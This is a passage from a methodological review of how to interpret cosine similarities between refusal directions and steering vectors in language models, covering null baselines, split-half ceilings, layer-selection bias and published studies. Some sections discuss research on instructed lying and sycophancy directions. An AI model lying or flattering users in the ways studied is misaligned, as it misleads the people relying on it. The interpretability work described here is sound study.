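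These figures also give a rotation of roughly 13 to 15 degrees. The true cosine would be about 0.964 if the two directions shared all their sampling error, and about 0.974 if they shared none.

A conservative rule misses small effects. At 4 bits, this one could not have detected a rotation of less than about 14 degrees (a cosine above 0.9699), so the observed angle of 15 degrees only just counted. Varshney is therefore right not to read the 8-bit verdict as a claim of equivalence. But the 8-bit cosine of 0.9999 is stronger evidence of equivalence than the verdict suggests. The prompts were the same for both models, so quantization moved the estimated direction by less than one degree, and the true rotation could be larger only if sampling error happened to cancel it. With a paired bootstrap, which resamples the same prompts in both models, the 8-bit result would probably have passed an equivalence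 test with any sensible margin, but Varshney did not fix a margin or run such a test.

### The published 0.996

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) reports a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after quantization by each of two methods, and concludes that quantized models keep the original refusal mechanism. Varshney objects that nobody can judge this cosine without knowing the sample size, and estimates the split-half cosine for several sizes using the class separation measured in the Qwen model. Llama's residual stream is wider than Qwen's, so the estimate can keep either the total separation or the separation per dimension the same.

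| Prompts per class | Split-half cosine, same total separation | Split-half cosine, same separation per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.984 |
| 256 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| 512 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| 1,024 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

With 100 prompts per class, 0.996 is well above both values, so the verdict would be "no movement detected". With 1,024 prompts per class, 0.996 is below the value in the last column and could be a sign of rotation.

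Varshney states that the sample size is unreported. Chhabra and Khalili don't give it beside the cosine, but they report in their description of the data that they computed refusal directions from 128 training prompts per class. With that sample size, Varshney's formula gives split-half values of 0.967 and 0.987, both below the published cosine of 0.996. If the separation in Qwen is a fair guide to Llama, the verdict is "no movement detected". This removes the suspicion that the published cosine was below its own reference value, but a verdict of "preserved" would still require a margin.

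### Choosing a layer

Chhabra and Khalili also tested pruned models, in which half the weights are set to zero, and found cosines of only 0.34 to 0.54 in Llama-2. However, they had selected the most effective layer and token position separately for each model. All three pruned copies had a different position from the original, and the two with the lowest cosines also had a different layer. The quantized copies kept both. The low cosines may therefore reflect the change of layer and position as much as damage from pruning. Comparing all the models at one fixed layer and position would separate the two effects.

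Computing the cosine at every layer and reporting only the highest distorts the result in the opposite direction. Suppose the team had found its 0.55 by searching 32 layers, each with a baseline standard deviation of 0.22. If the layers were independent, the highest of 32 chance cosines would average about 0.46, and about one search in five would reach 0.55 by chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of independent layers is smaller. With eight, the probability of reaching 0.55 by chance would still be about 0.05, compared with 0.007 for a single layer chosen in advance.

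*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: An Aristotelian View* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) addresses this problem for comparisons between whole models. Researchers often compute a similarity score for every pair of layers and report the maximum, so deeper models get more chances at a high score. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle which inputs correspond between the two models, applying the same shuffle to every layer, and take the maximum each time. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so the analyst does not have to guess the effective number of layers.

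Gröger and colleagues tested the method on random data with no real similarity. The raw maximum was higher with 128 layers than with 2, while the corrected maximum stayed stable. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the inflation. In real models, the correlation between one widely used similarity score and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, although the correction also adjusted for model width. These scores compare how two models arrange a set of inputs, but the argument also applies to cosines between difference vectors because it depends only on exchangeability. Grouped prompts again need shuffles that keep each group together.

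For a steering vector, the team applies one set of sign flips at all layers in each draw, recomputes every cosine and keeps the highest. The team can instead choose the layer on separate data.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to difference vectors. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they computed the direction from false to true statements twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie, and took the cosine between the two directions. They measured rotation as the largest drop in this cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. To test it, they shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times, recomputing both directions and the largest drop each time.

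| Task | Mean largest drop | p |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | < 0.0001 |
| Taking another person's viewpoint in space | 1.402 | < 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination (intended as a negative control) | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The results for lying and spatial viewpoint are convincing. A cosine can't exceed 1, so an average drop of 1.447 means that the later cosine averaged −0.447 or lower. Independent noise pulls a cosine towards zero but does not make it negative on average.

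The other two results do not fit the paper's main text, which reports rotation for agreeing with the user and treats hallucination as a case without it. For agreeing with the user, random labels produced a drop at least as large as the observed 1.162 in about 63 per cent of shuffles, so the test neither supports rotation nor rules it out. The user's opinion is always wrong in this task, so the model's answers are reversed between the two conditions. If later layers mainly reflect the answer, and both conditions receive the same shuffled labels, even the shuffled directions would tend to point opposite ways. Lying has the same structure, but its observed drop was larger.

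For hallucination, the cosine fell by more than chance predicts. Yang and colleagues caution that a single direction describes hallucinated answers poorly, and true and false statements were also harder to separate there. A fall of 0.881 could come from a loss of reliability in the later layers, without any rotation. A split-half ceiling at each layer would help distinguish lost reliability from rotation.

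### What to report beside the cosine

- The model, layer, token position and any rescaling of coordinates, and how the analyst chose the layer.
- The number of pairs or questions behind each vector, and the number of independent scenarios, templates or speakers.
- The length of each vector.
- The uncorrected cosine, with its interval and the unit of resampling.
- Each null baseline, with its recipe, standard deviation and p-value.
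- The individual cosines for all the unrelated contrasts.
- Both split-half cosines, the ceiling and the corrected cosine, even if it exceeds 1.
- For any claim that two directions are the same, the margin and when the analyst fixed it.

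## Published comparisons of prompts and steering vectors, and what agreement says about behaviour

Published cosines between vectors that steer a model in similar ways range from almost 0 to more than 0.8. Few papers report both a null baseline and a ceiling, but readers can often estimate one of them from the sample size, the model's width or other cosines in the same paper.

Five recent studies show how much this changes how we interpret a cosine. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compares vectors for roles such as Skeptic with a vector built to control sycophancy. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares the shift caused by extra dialogue in the prompt with the shift caused by fine-tuning. Heyman and Vandeputte compare vectors trained to imitate a prompt. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*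 compares vectors that make a model mention a misleading hint in its reasoning. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* compares vectors from text with vectors from images.

| Comparison | Model and $d$ | Data behind the vectors | Cosine | $1/\sqrt d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and sycophancy vectors | Gemma 2 27B, 4608 | About 2,000 pairs for the sycophancy vector | Below 0.17 | 0.015 |
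| Role and sycophancy vectors | Qwen 3 32B, 5120 | The same | About 0.11 or less | 0.014 |
| Dialogue context and fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B, 4096 | 120 items, separate from the 120 used for testing | 0.64 and 0.72 | 0.016 |
| Two imitations of one prompt | Llama-3.2-3B, 3072 | Up to 1,000 prompted responses | Low (plotted only) | 0.018 |
| Vectors for different hints | Gemma-3 12B, 3840 | About 280 prompts per hint | 0.49 to 0.82 for three of four hints | 0.016 |
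| Text and image vectors | UniAR, 8 billion parameters | 100 pairs per concept in each medium | 0.14 to 0.60 for five of eight concepts | 0.014 to 0.018 across three models |

### Small cosines with large effects

The role vectors come from a public library. Each is the model's mean activation while it plays a role minus its mean activation as the default assistant. Kelkar and colleagues added these vectors at one middle layer and measured the model's log-odds of choosing the answer that matched the user's stated opinion. They compared three "critical" roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) with the purpose-built sycophancy vector, which they subtracted because it points towards sycophancy.

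| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds, sycophancy vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Change in log-odds, average of three roles | −0.60 | −1.93 |
| Change in log-odds, random vectors at the roles' strength | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Change in log-odds, random vectors at the sycophancy vector's strength | −0.22 | −1.10 |
| Change in sycophantic answers, sycophancy vector | −8.9 points | −20.9 points |
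| Change in sycophantic answers, average of three roles | −9.2 points | −13.0 points |

Measured by log-odds, the roles had 68 per cent of the sycophancy vector's effect on Gemma and 98 per cent on Qwen. The order reverses when answers are counted instead, with 103 per cent on Gemma and 62 per cent on Qwen. The figure for Qwen also partly reflects the model's general sensitivity to steering, since an average random vector had 56 per cent of the sycophancy vector's effect there, and individual random vectors varied widely. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect on Qwen may not depend on direction. The result for Gemma is firmer, because every critical role was at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond the random mean.

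Kelkar and colleagues call the vectors nearly orthogonal, which is a fair description of the angle, since cosines below 0.17 correspond to at least 80 degrees. Whether cosines this small exceed chance depends on the baseline. Under the isotropic baseline, a cosine of 0.15 on Gemma would be about ten standard deviations from zero, and 0.11 on Qwen would be almost eight. Under a covariance-matched baseline with an effective dimension of 20, both would be well within chance. The study used random vectors as a control for behaviour but not for cosines, so it does not settle the question. Both models have open weights, so anyone can compute the covariance at the steering layer to find out.

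Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such low cosines. With 2,000 pairs, the sycophancy vector would have a reliability of about 0.98 even at a noise ratio of 31, the value implied by Braun's convergence curves. The study gives no split-half cosines for the role vectors, but the cosine between two of them, Peacekeeper and Pacifist, is 0.85 on Gemma. If their errors were independent, the ceiling for that pair would be at least about 0.85. However, both vectors are computed by subtracting the same default activations, so shared noise could have raised their cosine somewhat.

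A mismatch in token positions is a more plausible explanation, because the sycophancy vector comes from the last token of a multiple-choice prompt, while the role vectors come from responses the model wrote in character.

On Gemma, the critical role vectors have cosines of zero or above with the sycophancy vector, so adding them moves the activations slightly towards sycophancy along that direction, if at all. They still made the model less sycophantic. On Qwen, the cosines are negative, as expected, but no more than about 11 per cent of a role vector's length lies along the sycophancy vector. If effects added up in proportion to length, that component could not produce 98 per cent of the effect. Kelkar and colleagues rightly caution that a small component can have a large influence in later layers, so the geometry does not show that the vectors work through different mechanisms.

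### Why vectors with different directions can have the same effect

Let $f(h)$ be a score for the behaviour, such as the log-odds of a sycophantic answer, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the activation at the steering layer. The gradient is the direction in which a small push changes the score fastest. Pushing by a short distance $\alpha$ along a unit vector $v$ changes the score by approximately

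$$\Delta f \approx \alpha\, g\cdot v = \alpha\lVert g\rVert\cos(g,v).$$

Two vectors added at the same strength therefore have the same effect if they have the same cosine with $g$, whatever their cosine with each other. If those cosines with $g$ are $a$ and $b$, the cosine between the two vectors can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

With $a = b = 0.1$, this range runs from −0.98 to 1, so the vectors could be almost opposite and still steer equally well. Their cosine is a good guide to behaviour only when one of them lies close to $g$. A difference of means may not, because it measures how activations differ between two sets of texts, while $g$ depends on how later layers turn activations into an answer.

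The approximation holds for small changes to the activations, but useful steering often requires large ones. The gradient also varies from prompt to prompt. Both problems make real effects harder to predict from the formula, so the cosine determines behaviour even less.

### Similar cosines with different effects

Gupta and colleagues report the reverse case. In their study, a user suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, for example by adding "I think the answer is B." They call it caving when the model chooses that answer.

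The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training as an assistant, seldom goes along with a suggested answer when the question is in chat format, while a fine-tuned copy, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, often does. The fine-tuning vector is the fine-tuned copy's mean activation minus the base model's, on questions without any suggestion. The context vector is a prompt shift, the change in the base model's activations when eight ordinary turns of dialogue are placed before the same questions.

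They then added each vector to the base model and tested it on 120 other items. The table gives results for layers 12 and 14.

| Vector added | Cosine with the fine-tuning vector | Caving |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.18 |
| Random direction of similar length | – | 0.18 and 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning vector | 1 | 0.87 and 0.88 |
| Context vector | 0.64 and 0.72 | 0.53 and 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning shift on generic prompts | 0.70 and 0.68 | 0.28 |

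The last row is the fine-tuning shift measured on prompts that were not multiple-choice questions. Its cosine with the fine-tuning vector is about as high as the context vector's, but it added only about a seventh as much caving as the fine-tuning vector. The context vector added between a half and two thirds as much. These figures support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the cosine alone gives little information.

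Such a difference is geometrically possible even at cosines near 0.7. At layer 12, the context vector is about 50 degrees from the fine-tuning vector, and the generic shift is about 46 degrees from it. The context vector and the generic shift could therefore be as much as 96 degrees apart, in which case they would overlap with almost entirely different parts of the fine-tuning vector.

One likely difference is the format of the answer. The base model rarely answers correctly in chat format, so a vector that makes it cave may first have to make it answer with an option letter. A shift computed from multiple-choice questions would contain more of this formatting effect than a shift computed from other prompts. Vector length could also matter, because the researchers added the fine-tuning and context vectors unscaled. A shorter generic shift would steer less, and cosine similarity would not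 show this because it ignores length. Testing all three vectors at equal length would help separate these explanations.

### What the 0.64 needs for comparison

A cosine of 0.64 is about 40 standard deviations above zero under the isotropic baseline. However, both vectors subtract the base model's activations on the same questions, so noise in those activations raises their cosine. The bias is probably small here, because the real shifts should be much larger than the noise. Computing each vector from a different half of the questions would remove the bias.

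The same split would help estimate the ceiling. There are probably fewer than 120 distinct questions, because the same question can appear in several items with different kinds of suggestion. The vectors use the version without any suggestion, so these repeats add no new information, and reliability should depend on the number of distinct questions.

Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues could also provide a good unrelated contrast. It placed the same eight texts before the question as plain question-and-answer pairs, not marked as chat turns. On 383 items, caving was 0.62 with the chat turns, 0.33 with the plain version and 0.23 with neither. The plain version has nearly the same words and length but affects behaviour much less. If the activation shift it causes also had a cosine of about 0.65 with the fine-tuning vector, the agreement would come mostly from having extra text in the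 context. If the cosine were much lower, the chat format would be a better explanation.

As another baseline, the team could fine-tune a network with the same architecture but random initial weights on the same examples, then compute both vectors in the same way. Even in a random network, extra text changes what attention layers average over, and gradient updates move activations in directions that depend on the inputs. If this network gave a cosine near 0.64, the architecture and the data would be enough to produce the agreement, and the cosine would be no evidence that the trained model had learned to treat context like fine-tuning.

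A low cosine in the untrained network would be harder to interpret. Training creates broad directions for style, language and format, and two vectors can share these without sharing the behaviour of interest. An untrained network lacks these directions, so it can't replace unrelated contrasts in the trained network as a baseline.

### Vectors trained to imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte come closest to asking whether a steering vector can reproduce what a prompt does. They trained vectors to minimise the gap between steered and prompted activations. Both versions of their method add one vector at each layer, but one uses the same strength at every token and the other adjusts the strength for each token.

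On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the fixed vectors scored 95.8 for expressing the intended trait and the adjustable ones 92.5, compared with 91.5 for the prompt itself. These scores are averages over three traits, measured at the prompt's level of coherence. For sycophancy, though, the fixed and adjustable vectors had low cosine similarity with each other at individual layers, even where both kept the activations close to the prompted ones.

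Two methods can add different vectors at every layer and still reach the same activations, because each layer receives the sum of everything added before it. Suppose one method adds $(1,0)$ at one layer and $(0,1)$ at the next, and another adds them in the opposite order. If the layers pass these additions through unchanged, both methods have shifted the activation by $(1,1)$ after the second layer, although their vectors are at right angles at both layers. Real layers also transform what they receive, which gives the methods more ways to reach the same activations.

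For this comparison, the cosine between the accumulated shifts would be more informative than the cosine between the vectors added at one layer. Heyman and Vandeputte draw a similar conclusion. Because they trained the vectors for all layers together, each vector also depends on the later layers. To study a prompt's effect at one layer, they recommend replacing only that layer's contribution and leaving the prompt's effect on the other layers intact.

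They measured closeness by the relative error

$$e = \frac{\lVert\Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{steer}}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{prompt}}\rVert},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the accumulated shift at one token. An unsteered model has an error of exactly 1. This measure takes length into account, but an error below 1 also puts a lower limit on the cosine between the two shifts:

$$\cos(\Delta_{\text{prompt}},\Delta_{\text{steer}}) \ge \sqrt{1-e^2}.$$

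An error of 0.5 means the cosine is at least 0.87. For shifts of equal length, an error above 1 means the cosine is below 0.5. Methods that steered at a single layer had errors above 1 at that layer, so their activations were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. Their errors fell below 1 in later layers.

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured the error between different instructions for the same trait. Such a reference point for wording is rare, and splitting the questions cannot provide one. From layer 10 onwards, the vectors with adjustable strength were closer to the prompted activations than the equivalent instructions were to one another.

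Part of this advantage is to be expected, although the researchers found it surprising. Each instruction has its own quirks, whereas a method trained on several instructions can imitate their average. If the quirks are independent and equally large, the average of many instructions is about 0.71 times as far from each one as two instructions are from each other. With the five instructions in this study, the factor is about 0.63, because each instruction is part of the average. A fairer test would leave one instruction out of training and compare the vectors with it.

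### Vectors that transfer to other settings

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* builds a vector in one setting and uses it in another, which separates geometric from behavioural agreement. The prompts contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours that answer. The vectors come from the difference between responses whose reasoning mentions the hint and responses whose reasoning doesn't. The paper then measures how much each vector increases the share of responses that mention the hint.

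On Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of the four hints had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. The lowest is about 30 standard deviations above the mean of zero expected for random directions. But all four sets of prompts use questions from the same collection, so shared questions may account for some of the agreement. The vectors also come from different layers (7, 12, 15 and 41). If the fourth vector, which does not align with the others, is from layer 41, its depth may be the reason.

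The paper also allows a rough estimate of reliability. Vectors built from the model's own responses had a cosine of 0.80 with vectors built from written templates. The expected cosine cannot exceed $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$, and neither reliability can exceed 1, so each must be at least about $0.80^2 = 0.64$ if the errors are independent. The bound is this high even though a linear classifier trained on this model's activations could barely tell the two kinds of response apart on new questions from the same collection.

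Alignment between vectors predicted transfer poorly. A vector built from BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, transferred to other datasets even though it did not align with their vectors. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets aligned moderately but had almost no effect on most of the datasets.

The setting in which the vector was used mattered far more. Across pairs of hints, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.87 with the effect of the vector built for the test setting, but at only 0.11 with its own effect in the setting where it was built. Across datasets, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.22. The higher figures are inflated because both effects were measured on the same test items and against the same unsteered responses. When the two effects were measured on separate halves of the items, these correlations fell to 0.41 across hints and 0.75 across datasets. After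 a correction for noise like the one for cosines, both were consistent with 1, though the correction was imprecise across hints.

One possible explanation for this pattern is that the vectors share a component that makes the model more likely to mention hints, and that this component has a larger effect in some settings. Alternatively, many different vectors may have the same effect in those settings, as random vectors did for sycophancy in Qwen 3 32B. Steering with random and unrelated vectors at the same strength would help distinguish these explanations.

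### Text and image vectors

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* is unusual in comparing its cosines with both a random baseline and split-half values. It reports split-half cosines of at least 0.91, except for some image vectors at 0.45 to 0.84.

If these values come from halves of 50 pairs, the Spearman–Brown formula gives full-sample reliabilities of at least 0.95 for most vectors and 0.62 for the noisiest image vector. The lowest ceiling on the cosine between a text vector and an image vector would then be about 0.77. Noise could not explain the near-zero cosine between the text and image vectors for size in UniAR. The highest cosine, 0.60, would be below this ceiling, so even the best-aligned concept would have somewhat different directions in text and images.

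The paper measures transfer with an automatic judge, which picks whichever of a steered and an unsteered output shows more of a concept. Recovery is a transferred vector's score divided by the score of the vector built in the target medium. The closer two vectors for a concept are, the better they tend to transfer. Emotion fits this relation, with an average recovery of 0.95 in both directions. Left versus right also fits, since its vectors are nearly orthogonal in UniAR and transfer failed in most settings.

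Size fits this pattern less well. Averaged over models and layers, the text vectors for size had 1.12 times the image vectors' effect on images, while the image vectors had 0.32 times the text vectors' effect on text. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry.

Text vectors' high recoveries may be partly due to a weak denominator, the image vectors' score. In two of the three models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, image vectors steered images poorly, scoring 0.44 and 0.43 at the middle layers compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Text vectors could therefore reach average recoveries of 1.10 and 1.20 without steering especially well. The scores also have no clear zero, because a judge that guessed would be right about half the time unless it declared a tie. A score of 0.44 could therefore include a good deal of guessing. The scores are easier to interpret when compared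 with those of random vectors.

The evidence relating cosine to transfer also comes from only eight concepts. Within one model, a correlation over eight points must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Several of the concepts are similar, so the effective sample size may be smaller than eight.

### Effect and alignment at matched disturbance

The comparisons above vary strength as well as direction, so it is hard to say how much effect a given cosine should produce. Luo and colleagues' *SteerCheck* experiment on Qwen3-14B avoids this problem by matching strengths so that every direction disturbs the model's predictions on neutral prompts equally. The table gives each group's effect on sycophancy as a share of the original steering vector's effect.

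| Cosine with the steering vector | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 29 per cent |
| Near 0.30 | 73 per cent |
| Near 0.90 | 97 per cent |

If all directions had the same length and only the component along the steering vector mattered, the share would equal the cosine. The actual effect rises much faster. Matching the disturbance may be one reason. Suppose that a push at right angles to the steering vector disturbs neutral predictions only $k$ times as much as an equally long push along it, and that the two disturbances combine like the sides of a right triangle. A direction with cosine $c$ can then be longer before it reaches the limit, and its share of the full effect is

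$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+k^2(1-c^2)}}.$$

With $k = 0.29$, this gives 74 per cent at a cosine of 0.30 and 99 per cent at 0.90, close to the measured values. But it gives zero at a cosine of zero, where the measured value was 29 per cent. Some directions orthogonal to the steering vector must therefore have affected the measure of sycophancy too. A shift towards the word "No", which begins every desired answer, would be enough to produce this effect.

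The profile is descriptive and covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. Another behaviour could have a much steeper or flatter curve. In this setting, raising the cosine from 0.30 to 0.90 added only 24 percentage points to the effect. A team with a corrected cosine between those values would know little about how well its vector steered until it measured the behaviour.
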